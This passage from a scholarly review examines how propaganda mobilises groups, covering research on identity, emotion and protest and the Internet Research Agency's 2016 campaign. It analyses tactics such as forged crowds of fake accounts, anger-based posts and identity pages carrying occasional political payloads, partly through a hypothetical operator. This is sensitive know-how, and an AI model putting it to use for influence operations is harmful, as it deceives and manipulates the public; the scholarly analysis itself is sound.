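This proposal does not depend on any one theory of shared intention, because Hyska is interested in what has to be in place before people can form such an intention. People who want to act together first have to find each other, and much propaganda just helps like-minded people recognise one another. They also need emotional conditions such as trust and solidarity. Propagandists care about these preconditions because a group can coordinate in ways that the same people acting separately cannot. Taking part also changes people, though not always for long. Arendt noticed that members of totalitarian movements who had been ready to die for a doctrine stopped believing it as soon as the movement was gone.

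Propagandists rarely have to create a group from nothing. Hyska, in *Of Martyrs and Robots*, describes them as packing existing groups into new coalitions and cracking others apart. In the factory town, an operator could set former workers against the newcomers who sit with them on a residents' association, then unite the workers with shopkeepers who resent the council over parking. The operator could do both without saying anything false about the factory.

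Jacques Ellul anticipated part of this. He stressed action over ideas, and he distinguished "pre-propaganda", which roughly corresponds to what Arendt describes as drawing people in, from the propaganda that exploits an audience once it is ready. But he also thought modern propaganda makes people cling irrationally to a course of action, so Hyska counts him as an opponent on that point.

Wimberly finds a similar aim in the archives of Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations. In 1928 the American Tobacco Company hired Bernays to get more women to smoke, when most Americans thought it disreputable for women to smoke in public. After consulting a psychoanalyst, Bernays arranged for society debutantes to smoke during New York's 1929 Easter parade and tell reporters that cigarettes stood for women's liberation. The campaign probably spread some false beliefs about smoking, but Wimberly argues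 that Bernays mainly wanted to create a new public of women who saw smoking as part of who they were. The archives are good evidence of Bernays's aims but weaker evidence that he achieved them, since he had a very high opinion of his methods. Wimberly doesn't assess whether they were effective.

Hyska agrees that shaping a group requires changing what its members believe, but she argues that the beliefs involved have nothing distinctive in common. Some are true and others false, and people reach some by careful reasoning and others by none. If they share anything, it is that when enough people act on them at once, the result is group action or inaction. Hyska treats this effect on groups as necessary for propaganda but not as a full definition, so a secretary who emails a date for the office picnic is not automatically a propagandist.

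Hyska's condition may be too strong even as a necessary one. A hostile government could ruin a bank by spreading a rumour that it was about to fail, even if each customer who withdrew money acted alone. Hyska might say that the rumour destroyed the customers' capacity to hold firm together. But if that counts, it is hard to think of a mass effect that would not count.

### Stories that rally a group

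A theory of group formation also has to explain why people rally round one story and not another. Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby (2020), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood*, look for the answer in human evolution. They suggest that beliefs have uses other than accuracy, and that these uses become more important when groups are in conflict. They offer this as an alternative to the common assumption that people share falsehoods because they are too ignorant or lazy to check them.

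Petersen and colleagues start from conflict between animals. Rival stags roar at each other and then walk side by side to judge each other's size, and often one withdraws before they fight. Human groups assess each other too, but their strength depends heavily on numbers, commitment and coordination. A group has an advantage if its members all attend to the same threat at the same moment. Petersen and colleagues therefore propose that people evolved to pass on information that mobilizes their side, whether or not it is true.

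Petersen and colleagues' main example is Donald Horowitz's research on ethnic riots. Before these riots, rumours tend to spread that the other group has poisoned wells, killed children or is about to attack. The supposed events are usually said to have happened in secret, so nobody can check them. In their view, such a rumour fixes everyone's attention on one enemy and suggests how much violence the occasion calls for. People who repeat it signal that they are ready to act, and listeners want to find out "how many are ready?"

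Repeating a story can also signal loyalty to a group. Anyone can believe an obvious truth, so believing it reveals nothing about a person's loyalties. A claim that outsiders find absurd or disgusting is a better signal, because people seldom pick it up outside the group, and repeating it makes them unwelcome elsewhere. Fake accounts could weaken this signal, because a language model can fluently reproduce a group's oddest claims and an invented person has no outside friendships to lose.

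Petersen and colleagues say they are offering hypotheses. They do not try to provide firm evidence for them, or for the claim that natural selection produced the psychology they describe. Some of the findings they cite also have simpler explanations. In a large study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, false news spread faster and further than true news, but it was also more novel and more emotional, so perhaps people just enjoy passing on surprising stories. Petersen and colleagues also use "false" very broadly, to include anything people share without regard to its truth, and even value judgements, which they think cannot be true or false. Still, their theory gives actual falsehood a larger role than Hyska's does. They think real events are seldom gruesome enough to set off a mass mobilization, so an invented atrocity will often mobilize people more effectively than a real one.

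### From feeling to certainty

Langlois and Sharp claim that feeling guides people before they reason, and they use a parable from Indian philosophy to explain how a passing reaction becomes a settled conviction. A man enters a dark room, mistakes a coiled rope for a snake, and runs out shouting. Jumping back was sensible, they argue, because it might have been a snake. The trouble starts when he can't admit his mistake, swears he saw the thing move, and decides that somebody planted the rope to make him look foolish. His fear has become a certainty, and he now has a reason to reject any correction. Social media feeds can reinforce this process by repeatedly showing people the same kind of emotional content.

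Their best-documented example concerns monosodium glutamate (MSG). Since the late 1960s, people in North America have complained of headaches and other pains after eating Chinese food and blamed the MSG in it. But studies found that most people who complained did not react when they ate MSG without knowing it. Langlois and Sharp conclude that these people really felt something, a racist fear absorbed from stories about Chinese food. The studies support a narrower conclusion, that expecting to feel ill can make people feel ill. An expectation is a kind of belief, so the case suggests that beliefs produce feelings as well as the reverse.

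Military writers in NATO countries often call efforts to exploit such reactions "cognitive warfare". Strategic theorists who follow Clausewitz would object to "warfare", since they reserve "war" for conflicts in which both sides use violence or are prepared to. "Cognitive" is also a poor choice, because it draws attention to thinking and away from the emotions that turn thoughts into action. One proposal from strategic studies is to call these efforts "attempted subversion" instead, meaning an attempt to create or deepen conflict within a society, and to name the emotion involved, as in "fear-based" or "anger-based" subversion.

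Naming the emotion is useful because different emotions lead people to do different things. Frightened people notice threats, judge risks pessimistically and look for safety. Angry people look for someone to blame, think less carefully and take risks more readily. An operator who wanted a crowd at the gates would probably do better with anger, and one who wanted people to stay away might prefer fear. The word "attempted" matters because an operator may fail to stir the emotion, and people often control their feelings or do not act on them. Defenders would be wrong to treat strong feeling as a weakness in itself, because emotions also hold societies together. Fear of an outside enemy, for example, can unite a town that fear of the neighbours would split. The new label suits the factory operator, who wants to turn the town against its council, but not Bernays, who wanted customers.

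### Do emotions bring beliefs with them?

Emotions and beliefs are hard to separate, though much of this writing treats them as rival targets. Residents who fear the warehouse see it as dangerous, and those who are angry at the council see it as having done wrong. An operator who makes residents afraid has therefore given them something very like a belief, which may be mistaken. Langlois and Sharp partly agree, since they hold that affect acts on ideas as well as bodies. *The irrationality of propaganda*, a chapter that rejects the usual definitions, also treats the contrast between reason and emotion as contentious. Propaganda does not have to be emotional, either. Bonard and colleagues point out that tobacco companies cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer with arguments that looked factual and scientific.

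Even so, an emotion is not just a belief. People can be frightened of a spider they know to be harmless. An operator can also change how strongly or how often people feel something without changing what they think. A former worker who sees the post about the Christmas lights already believes, correctly, that the factory has closed and that this is a loss. A month of such posts could keep the grief fresh and make the worker more willing to come when someone suggests meeting on Saturday. There is no agreed measure of how much a closed factory should matter to the people who worked there, so a critic would struggle to show that the posts make the closure seem more important than it should.

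### A forged crowd is a falsehood

The belief account is stronger for synthetic consensus, which gives readers a false belief about the group. Bonard and colleagues' wide notion of a message covers this case because the operator relies on readers to infer that separate accounts belong to independent people. *A theory of manipulative speech* fits even more closely. It describes manipulation as covertly strategic speech, in which speakers pursue their own goals at the audience's expense while taking steps to seem cooperative, as the operator does by asking after Ruth's bad knee.

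This kind of deception separates the forged crowd from Hyska's main examples. The Chinese state really can fill the airwaves at seven o'clock, and the police in Berne really did attack the protesters, but a forged crowd only imitates evidence. Petersen and colleagues mention the film *Beau Geste*, in which the few surviving defenders of a fort prop up their dead comrades along the parapet with rifles so that the besiegers will overestimate the fort's strength. Besiegers who count the rifles are reasoning well, and so is Ruth when she counts her neighbours. Hyska is right that the audience need not be irrational, and defenders of the belief account are right that someone is deceiving it.

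The operation can also do harm by undermining the independent judgment that the jury theorem requires. If hundreds of residents take their view of the sale from the same forty accounts, the majority is little more likely to be right than the operator, even if every post about the sale is accurate.

### Two routes to the gates

There is still a distinction between kinds of belief, and between the ways they lead to action. For example, suppose Ruth values a well-attended march at *b* and standing at the gates with three other people at −*c*, and thinks the chance of a good turnout is *p*. She should go if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* must be greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If *b* is 2 and *c* is 6, she has to be more than 75 per cent sure of a good turnout. She thinks the chance is 50 per cent, so she stays at home.

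An operator might persuade her that the council turned down a rescue offer, which could make the march worth more to her, but *b* would have to more than triple for this alone to get her to go. Anger might make her care less about looking foolish, which would be enough if it cut *c* to below 2. Forty accounts that write "I'm in" could get her to go by raising *p* from 50 to 80 per cent, even if her opinion of the council stayed the same. The union pamphlet and the seven o'clock news make her less likely to go, because they make success look less likely or failure look worse.

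The two routes overlap. Forty angry neighbours give Ruth some evidence that there is something to be angry about, so a forged crowd may also change what she thinks of the council. The calculation also leaves out group identity, except where belonging makes the march worth more to her. If Ruth thinks of herself first as one of the factory families, she may go because the families are going, without weighing the odds, much as Tuomela describes people in the we-mode.

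Influence operations therefore do not bypass belief, but they can bring people out, or keep them at home, without changing anyone's mind about events, people or policies. Some can do this without falsehood, such as a government that openly displays its power or a manager with true stories about lost jobs. An operator who has to invent forty neighbours cannot, although the only falsehoods may be about who is posting and how many they are, not about the factory. Hyska needed only possible cases to make her argument, so they do not show how often real campaigns work this way.

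## When do emotion and identity lead people online to act together?

Ruth might march only because she expects others to come. Social psychologists have asked thousands of people what leads them to join real protests, and Facebook has tested voting reminders on millions of its users. The results are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Some count what people post or share (expression), others use questionnaires to measure feelings, opinions and stated intentions (attitudes), and only a few check whether people marched or voted (action). Someone can share a post about the factory and stay at home on Saturday, or march without posting. Most of the studies are also correlational, so they show that two things go together but not that one caused the other. Experiments that assign people to conditions at random can show cause.

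### The social identity model

Hardship alone is a poor predictor of protest. A 1949 study of American soldiers suggested why. Military police were promoted slowly but were more satisfied than air corpsmen, who were promoted quickly, apparently because the police did not compare themselves with the air corps. Psychologists built relative deprivation theory on findings like this. It holds that people protest when comparing themselves with others makes them feel unjustly treated. Critics replied in the 1970s that nearly every society has injustice to resent, so protest must depend more on whether people have organisations, resources and a reasonable chance of success. In the same decade, Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory, which assumes that people want to think well of their groups. Members of a low-status group who cannot leave it may try to improve its position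 together if they think that position is unfair and could change.

Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined these ideas in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*. They proposed that three things lead people to act: identifying with a group, a sense that the group suffers injustice, and belief in the group's efficacy, meaning its power to put things right by acting together. Identifying with the group leads people to act directly and also strengthens the other two. If Ruth thinks of herself as one of the factory families, she will see the closure as something the council did to "us", and she may more readily believe that "we" can make the council listen.

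To test the model, van Zomeren and colleagues pooled 182 samples from earlier research. They found average correlations with collective action of .38 for identity, .35 for injustice and .34 for efficacy, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Psychologists call correlations of this size medium. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that a predictor accounts for, so identity accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences in how far people support or join protests. Individual results varied widely, with those for identity ranging from −.23 to .82.

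Collective action correlated more strongly with feelings about injustice, such as anger on the group's behalf (.49), than with judgements that the group was being treated unfairly or measures that mixed feeling with judgement (.31). This supports the view that emotion does more than information to mobilize people. But anger and belief are hard to separate, so a question about anger partly measures belief.

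Identifying with a movement also predicted action better than identifying with the disadvantaged group it speaks for (.43 against .34). Identifying as a feminist, for example, should predict marching for women's rights better than identifying as a woman does. An operator might therefore gain more by persuading the factory families to see themselves as campaigners than by reminding them that they are factory families. The families' grievance is also promising for an operator, because injustice and efficacy predicted protest better when the trouble was sudden, such as a new tax or a plant in the neighbourhood, than when it was lasting discrimination. Identity predicted protest equally well in both cases.

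The main weakness of this evidence is that in most of the studies, "collective action" meant saying that you supported a protest or would join it. In 2021, Agostini and van Zomeren, in *Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model of Why People Engage*, repeated the analysis with 403 samples and added a fourth motive, moral conviction. The correlations with measured behaviour were .30 for identity, .25 for injustice and .24 for efficacy, compared with .43, .39 and .40 for intentions or attitudes. The four motives together accounted for about 27 per cent of the differences between people. Identity predicted online action at least as well as offline action.

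Cause is harder to establish. Van Zomeren and colleagues found that studies designed to allow causal conclusions gave much the same results as the rest, except that the correlation for identity was somewhat lower (.30 against .41), a gap that could be due to chance. But Agostini and van Zomeren counted only 6 of 264 identity samples and 9 of 259 injustice samples as allowing such conclusions. Protest may also create identity, because people who protest together can come to feel more like a group. *Collective identity in collective action* (2023), a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, also notes that quantitative studies of whether collective identity drives participation are inconsistent. The model is a well-supported description of what people who protest tend to think and feel, but it doesn't show whether an outsider can produce those thoughts and feelings, or whether a crowd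 would then act on them.

### Emotion in the feed

In a notorious experiment, Facebook tested whether feeds can pass on moods by changing what 689,003 users saw for a week in January 2012. Researchers hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, while people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest change was about one word in a thousand.

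Because Facebook chose the groups at random, the experiment can show that changes to the feed caused changes in what people wrote. But software only counted the emotional words in their posts, which may not match how they felt. Someone whose friends are having a bad week, for example, may keep good news to themselves out of tact. Kramer and colleagues nonetheless concluded that people came to feel the same emotions as their friends without being aware of it, which word counts can't establish. The journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* about whether users had given informed consent and had a chance to opt out. As evidence about influence operations, the experiment mostly shows that a general change of mood in the feed has little effect on the average person in a week. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that an effect this small can still add up across hundreds of millions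 of users, but it is not obvious that it would lead to collective action such as a march.

In 2017, William Brady and colleagues looked at a narrower kind of language, words that are both moral and emotional, such as "shameful" or "evil". They studied 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and found that each such word in a tweet was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* gives the same figure.

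Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that the method could establish moral contagion. They tested an absurd rival, "XYZ contagion", in which the number of X's, Y's and Z's in a tweet predicts how far it spreads. Tweets with more of these letters spread further in four of six datasets, including tweets about COVID-19 and the 2016 US election. In very large, noisy datasets, almost any feature of a text can correlate with sharing. The moral contagion model also predicted the spread of new tweets no better than the XYZ model did.

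In 2025, Brady, Rathje and colleagues published *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, which reports a replication on 849,266 tweets, with the analysis fixed in advance, and a pooled analysis of the available studies. The pooled estimate was about 13 per cent more sharing for each moral-emotional word. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, because a chance pattern should not keep appearing in the same direction. These results do not establish that the words caused the sharing, since nobody assigned them at random and people use stronger language about bigger events, which others would share anyway. The studies also measured expression rather than collective action, so an operator who writes "shameful" in every post might get more retweets without getting anyone to turn up in person.

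Angry posts can also change what people believe about their group. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted about politics and asked how outraged they had felt. Other people then read the posts and estimated the writers' outrage. Readers consistently thought the writers were angrier than the writers said they had been, and the error was larger among readers who spent more time on social media to learn about politics. Some of the gap may come from writers who had cooled down or did not like to admit how angry they had been.

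The team then ran experiments, which do show a causal effect on attitudes. When people overestimated the outrage of individual writers, they also overestimated how angry the group was as a whole. They came to see its members as more extreme and more hostile to the other side, and hostile talk as more normal. Sincere posts already produce this distortion, so an operator may only need to add to it.

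Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of feed ranking in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers used X through a browser extension. A language model identified posts in their feeds that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down some volunteers' feeds and up others', and left a comparison group's feeds unchanged. X was not involved in the study. Volunteers who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compared this to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The reranking also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling.

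The experiment shows that ranking changes attitudes without anyone having to write new posts, false or otherwise. A two-point shift is small for one person, and ten days is too short to know whether it would last or grow. But the result supports the idea that hostile posts change how people feel about a rival group, at least among people willing to install a researcher's software.

Theorists often arrange findings like these into a sequence. Wood (2026), in *Weaponized narratives*, proposes that people become immersed in a hostile story, then align themselves with the group it favours, then feel the emotion it is meant to provoke, and finally behave differently. The feed experiments give some support to the step from exposure to feeling, but none of them tracked whether people went on to march or vote.

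### Alan Kurdi and "All Eyes on Rafah"

On 2 September 2015, Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy whom most reports called Aylan, drowned when his family tried to cross the Mediterranean. Photographs of his body on a Turkish beach drew more than 30,000 retweets within twelve hours. Governments announced new places for refugees within weeks, and many observers credited the photographs.

Smith, McGarty and Thomas (2018), in *After Aylan Kurdi*, asked whether people who tweeted about Kurdi went on supporting refugees. They collected 41,253 original tweets by 373 British users who had tweeted about refugees. The tweets came from the week before the photographs of him appeared, the week they appeared, and one week ten weeks later, just after terrorists had attacked Paris. In a software word count, explicitly pro-refugee words rose from 0.06 per cent of all words in the first week to 0.81 per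 cent in the second, then fell to 0.12 per cent in the third.

Tweeting about Kurdi had no direct link to expressing solidarity with refugees ten weeks later, only a small indirect one. People who tweeted more about the boy also wrote more about threats at the time, mostly threats *to* refugees, and more about harm ten weeks later. People who wrote about threats or harm expressed more solidarity. The total indirect effect was .05, so a user one standard deviation above average in tweeting about Kurdi was a twentieth of a standard deviation above average in later solidarity.

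Smith and colleagues went too far in thinking that this refuted the charge of "slacktivism", the idea that easy online gestures fade quickly or take the place of real effort. Their measure of solidarity combined pro-refugee words with general words about loyalty, friendship and collective action, and people had other reasons to use those general words in the week after a massacre. On pro-refugee words alone, those who had tweeted most about Kurdi did not stand out ten weeks later. The study was also correlational and measured what people expressed, so it does not show who gave money or took in a family. The photographs do seem to have reached beyond existing supporters, since people who had expressed pro-refugee opinions the week before were no more likely than others to tweet about the boy.

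Thomas, Cary and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Social Media in Shaping Solidarity and Compassion Fade*, surveyed 237 people at the peak of sympathy in September 2015 and again a year later, and found that their solidarity had declined. Changes in engagement with the issue on social media helped to explain the decline, but people who lose interest also post less, so it is unclear which came first. Expressions of solidarity can fade faster. After a gunman killed eight people, most of them Asian women, at spas in Atlanta in 2021, the share of tweets mentioning Asians that expressed solidarity rose from 22.7 to 27.2 per cent and was back at its earlier level in about two weeks, according to *Solidarity and strife after the Atlanta spa shootings*.

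"All Eyes on Rafah" is the closest equivalent with an AI-made image. In late May 2024, an Israeli strike killed dozens of people in a tent camp in Rafah, in southern Gaza. An Instagram user in Malaysia posted a picture of rows of tents with the slogan spelled out among them. The picture looked nothing like Rafah and had snowy mountains in the background. Instagram's "Add Yours" feature let others repost it to their own stories with a couple of taps, and more than 40 million did so within days.

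No one has shown that the picture was part of an influence operation, and the people who shared it were real and seem to have been sincere. It made no factual claim that a fact-checker could rate. It came close to meeting the conditions for a collective emotion, because sharers cared about the same thing and could see from Instagram's count of how many others had joined in that the feeling was common. Some critics complained that a tidy, invented landscape had crowded out photographs by journalists in Gaza. The lack of blood probably helped the picture spread, because platforms often restrict graphic images and many people do not want to post them.

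The effects of the sharing are much less clear. Forty million shares measure expression, but not how many sharers gave money, wrote to a politician or joined a march, or how many would have done so anyway. The diplomatic events of that month are also poor evidence, because the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah on 24 May, before the picture took off, and Israel continued the offensive afterwards. Researchers could have learned more by following a sample of Instagram users who saw the image and comparing those who shared it with those who did not, although the two groups would have differed from the start.

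Sharing might even have made some people less likely to do more. Other researchers call easy public gestures "performative allyship" when people make them to feel good or look good, and *Motivations to engage in collective action* describes this criticism in connection with both Kurdi and the war in Ukraine. But people who enjoy looking good can also take further action. Judging by the studies of Kurdi, most people's engagement with Rafah probably fell away within months, while a minority stayed involved.

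### From posts to marches and votes

To study action, researchers need to know who turned up. In *Digital traces of offline mobilization*, Smith, Piwek and colleagues (2023) studied the People's Vote march of 20 October 2018, when an estimated 700,000 people came to London to oppose Brexit. They trained software on 7,592 tweets that 759 users had posted on the day, and it identified who had attended with 80 per cent accuracy. The task was made easier because people at a march tend to tweet that they are there and to arrange where to meet.

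The team then looked back over a year of tweets by 209 of these users, 277,556 in all. They measured "online polarization" as an increase in how intensely a person posted about Brexit. People who became more intense were no more likely to march, but those who had received more likes on their Brexit posts were. Smith, Piwek and colleagues interpret a like as validation, a sign that others share the grievance. *Digital traces of offline mobilisation*, a summary of the research from CREST, the security research centre that funded it, describes such validation as a foundation for action offline.

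If this interpretation is right, the response people get from others matters more than how strongly they express the grievance. Likes are also easy to fake. But the finding is correlational, and friendships could explain it. People with many friends in the anti-Brexit movement would have received more likes and also had more people to travel to London with. To find out whether the likes themselves mattered, researchers would have to assign them at random and see who marched.

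*Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* (2024) compared posts by 26 far-right extremists who went on to take extremist action with posts by 48 who held similar views and did not. Here too, strong views did not distinguish those who acted. Across 119,473 posts, the two groups did not differ in hateful and ideological content, but those who acted had written more about violence, planning and logistics. The sample is small, and people may write about logistics because they have already decided to act. Still, the result fits the People's Vote study, in which marchers often tweeted about arrangements. Distinguishing complaints from arrangements also matters for detection. *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media* (Pera and Aiello, 2025) describes classifiers trained to separate posts that identify a problem from calls to act, statements of intent and reports of taking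 part.

The best evidence about action comes from elections, because in many American states anyone can look up who voted. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed nearly all its adult American users a reminder to vote, with a link to find a polling place, an "I Voted" button, and a counter of how many users had pressed it. Most users also saw the profile pictures of up to six friends who had pressed the button. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared the users who saw these pictures with about 611,000 randomly chosen users who saw the reminder without them and about 613,000 who saw no reminder. The researchers then checked the public voting records of 6.3 million of the users.

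Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than in either of the other groups. The reminder without faces had an estimated effect of zero, with a margin of error of more than half a percentage point either way, so it may have had a small effect. The direct comparison still shows that adding the faces raised turnout. The experiment also shows that it is risky to treat expression as a stand-in for action, because the faces made people about two percentage points more likely to press "I Voted", roughly five times the increase in actual voting.

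Much of the effect seems to have spread between friends. For each close friend who had received the message with faces, a person was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Friends who rarely interacted on Facebook had no detectable effect on each other's voting. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends, and they thought some of the influence between friends probably happened face to face. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017) reports an increase of 0.24 percentage points and about 270,000 extra votes, again mostly through close friends. The evidence for the direct effect was weaker this time and depended on adjusting for who had voted in 2010.

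Both experiments measured what people did and showed that the messages affected it, though the messages didn't mention injustice, anger or which side to support. So seeing that others are acting can lead people to act without changing their political opinions, as might happen with Ruth. These results may not carry over to protest, though, because voting is private and lawful, most people already think they should do it, and each vote counts even if the neighbours stay at home. A protest can fail if too few people come, which might make other people's intentions matter more.

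Information can also matter when people lack it. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* reports that in a 2026 experiment with a simulated version of Facebook, the number of participants who had heard of a coming special election rose from 55 to 131 out of 267 after they saw go-vote reminders. Awareness barely changed in a comparison group that saw no reminders. The experiment measured awareness and intention, not turnout. Most Americans already knew about the November 2010 election, but a resident who has never heard of Saturday's march cannot join it, however strongly she identifies with the factory families.

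The voting experiments are discouraging for an operator with forty invented neighbours. The reminder without faces still had the counter showing that millions of strangers had taken part, but it had no measurable effect. People responded to seeing friends they recognised, and the effect spread through close friends. Fake accounts start out as strangers. To gain a friend's influence, an operator would have to spend months building relationships, as the accounts in Ruth's chat did when they asked about her knee. Otherwise, the operator would have to get real residents to pass the invitation on, as Russian operators did in 2016 when they recruited Americans to help stage rallies in the United States.

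## What did Russia's 2016 campaign show about identity and its effects?

The Russian operators who recruited those Americans worked for the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that paid staff to pose as ordinary people online. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, owned it. Its employees wrote by hand what an operator today could get from a language model, and the platforms closed its known accounts in 2017. The campaign is the best-documented influence operation from before generative AI, because the platforms gave Congress the agency's posts and researchers matched some of them with surveys of people who might have seen them.

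The main official account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose volume on social media came out in October 2019. In 2015 the Internet Research Agency had about 400 employees working twelve-hour shifts, and by July 2016 its American department had more than eighty. Managers handed out lists of American holidays so that posts would fit the calendar. Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, had to write five political posts, ten non-political ones and at least 150 comments on colleagues' posts in a shift. Employees wrote these comments by hand to create a false appearance of consensus.

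### Audiences first, politics later

The agency presented each of its pages as belonging to a particular group of Americans. "Blacktivist" addressed Black Americans and drew 11.2 million likes, shares and other responses on Facebook. "United Muslims of America" had more than 325,000 followers, "Heart of Texas" more than 250,000, and the Christian page "Army of Jesus" more than 216,000. On Instagram, "@american.veterans" had about 216,000 followers.

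Most of what attracted these followers had nothing to do with the election. In late October 2016, the operators of Army of Jesus posted devotional lines such as "Jesus will always be by your side." On 1 November, a week before the vote, they wrote "HILLARY APPROVES REMOVAL OF GOD FROM THE PLEDGE OF ALLEGIANCE", and the next day they returned to devotional posts. The committee calls such a political post the "payload". A former employee described a similar routine, in which staff wrote about cakes or music they liked and occasionally added a political post.

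Only 7 per cent of the agency's Facebook posts and 6 per cent of its tweets named Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. The committee warned that such counts can mislead, since the harmless posts may have been meant to win trust for the few that mattered. This theory is plausible but hard to refute, because any harmless post can count as preparation.

Many of the identity posts were themselves political. New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, an analysis for the committee, found dozens of pages and accounts for Black audiences, compared with one or two for each of the other ethnic or religious groups. Some told readers "Our Votes Don't Matter", or that a vote for the Green candidate Jill Stein was not wasted. Young Mie Kim, who studied the agency's advertisements, found no comparable effort to keep right-wing voters at home. During the Cold War, the Soviet KGB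 had sent sixty Black organisations forged letters about invented atrocities by the Jewish Defense League, a militant group. The agency had less need to invent stories because it could use real cases of American police violence.

### Two crowds in Houston

In spring 2015, the agency tried to draw a crowd in New York by advertising free hot dogs on Facebook. According to the Russian news outlet RBC, enough people responded that the operators began using Facebook's event pages in earnest.

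The Texas Tribune (2017) reported that Heart of Texas, which campaigned for Texan secession, announced a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas" at noon on 21 May 2016 outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. United Muslims of America then advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Neither advertisement mentioned the other event. About 12,000 people viewed the Heart of Texas advertisement and more than 2,700 viewed the other, according to figures from Senator Richard Burr, the committee's chairman, that Business Insider published. The two crowds confronted and abused each other in the street. The agency had organised both rallies from St Petersburg for $200.

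Burr said fewer than 100 people came, according to Vice's *Russian Facebook Trolls Got Two Groups of People to Protest Each Other*. Most of them were counter-protesters. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency* describes an interview study that estimated the Heart of Texas crowd at no more than a dozen and the counter-protest at up to 100.

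The counter-protesters dispute the common claim that Russia organised both sides. One of them, Chris Martin, told the San Antonio Current that he had never seen the Russian event. A friend had sent him a real Houstonian's invitation with the same name, place and time. The people interviewed for the study also said that activists had called the counter-protest through their existing networks, in response to the Heart of Texas page. The counter-protesters have an obvious reason to deny that Russia manipulated them, but their account would explain the lopsided turnout. It also fits the Facebook voting experiments, in which close friends influenced people but strangers did not.

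Facebook found that 13 of the agency's pages had promoted at least 130 events. About 338,300 accounts engaged with them, 62,500 said they would attend and another 25,800 said they were interested. On average, about 480 accounts per event said they would attend, several times the number of people who came to Houston. These are counts of clicks, like the figures for the "I Voted" button, and don't show how many people attended.

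### Sincere participants

Operators needed real people for these events. RBC estimated that the agency spent about $80,000 to support 100 American activists, who organised some 40 protests. The agency paid one activist roughly $700 to teach twelve self-defence classes in a park. For rallies in Florida, it paid people to portray Clinton in a cage on the back of a truck. Its operators, posing as Americans, also asked Trump campaign staff for help with rallies and sometimes got it. After the election, the operators promoted one rally in New York to support Trump and another to protest against him.

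*Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) summarises a general account by the researcher Kate Starbird and colleagues, in which information operations are partly collaborative. In their account, operators seek out online crowds, join them and use what the crowds are already doing, so the result mixes orchestrated and spontaneous activity. The self-defence classes fit this description well, because the teacher and pupils were sincere and the classes took place.

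This account makes it harder to say what an operation caused. If an activist would have held a protest anyway, the agency's money may have paid only for a better sound system. It also complicates the idea that participants were simply dupes. The Houston counter-protesters came with friends they could see and talk to, so they could share an intention to protest under any of the main philosophical theories of shared intention, whoever had provoked the protest.

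### How much of the content was false?

*Your Friendly Neighborhood Troll* (Yin, Roscher and colleagues, 2018) examined about 209,000 links that 556 of the agency's Twitter accounts posted between January and November 2016. Thirty per cent led to local news outlets and 11 per cent to national ones. Only 6 per cent led to "junk news" sites, known for things such as falsehoods, conspiracy theories and extreme bias. The figure was 4 per cent for politically engaged Twitter users and 0.4 per cent for a random sample. Almost half of the agency's accounts never linked to a junk site. Junk links became more common before the election, rising from fewer than 500 a week to as many as 2,000.

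These figures do not show how much of the content was false, because Yin and colleagues rated websites, not individual stories, and left out tweets without links, where an operator could claim anything. The local news figure is also less impressive than it looks, because 27 highly automated accounts posing as local news outlets supplied 80 per cent of those links, and few people engaged with them.

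Accounts that posed as partisans got more response, but still averaged fewer than fifty likes and retweets per link. Those posing as left-wing Americans picked local stories about police brutality, while those posing as right-wing Americans picked stories about violence by minorities. This selection could mislead readers even if every story was accurate. *Russian Trolls and Fake News*, another study of the agency's Twitter accounts, also concluded that they relied mainly on appeals to identity rather than false information. John Kelly, who helped lead one of the committee's research teams, told senators that in a propaganda outfit "most of what you publish is factual so that you're taken seriously".

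One former employee disagreed, recalling hundreds of colleagues who were "all writing absolute untruths". But he was describing the agency in general, and more than half of its tweets were in Russian. The committee also found deliberately falsified news articles in the material aimed at Americans. Nearly everything the agency posted to Americans, including the prayers, misrepresented who was posting it.

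### Did it change opinions or votes?

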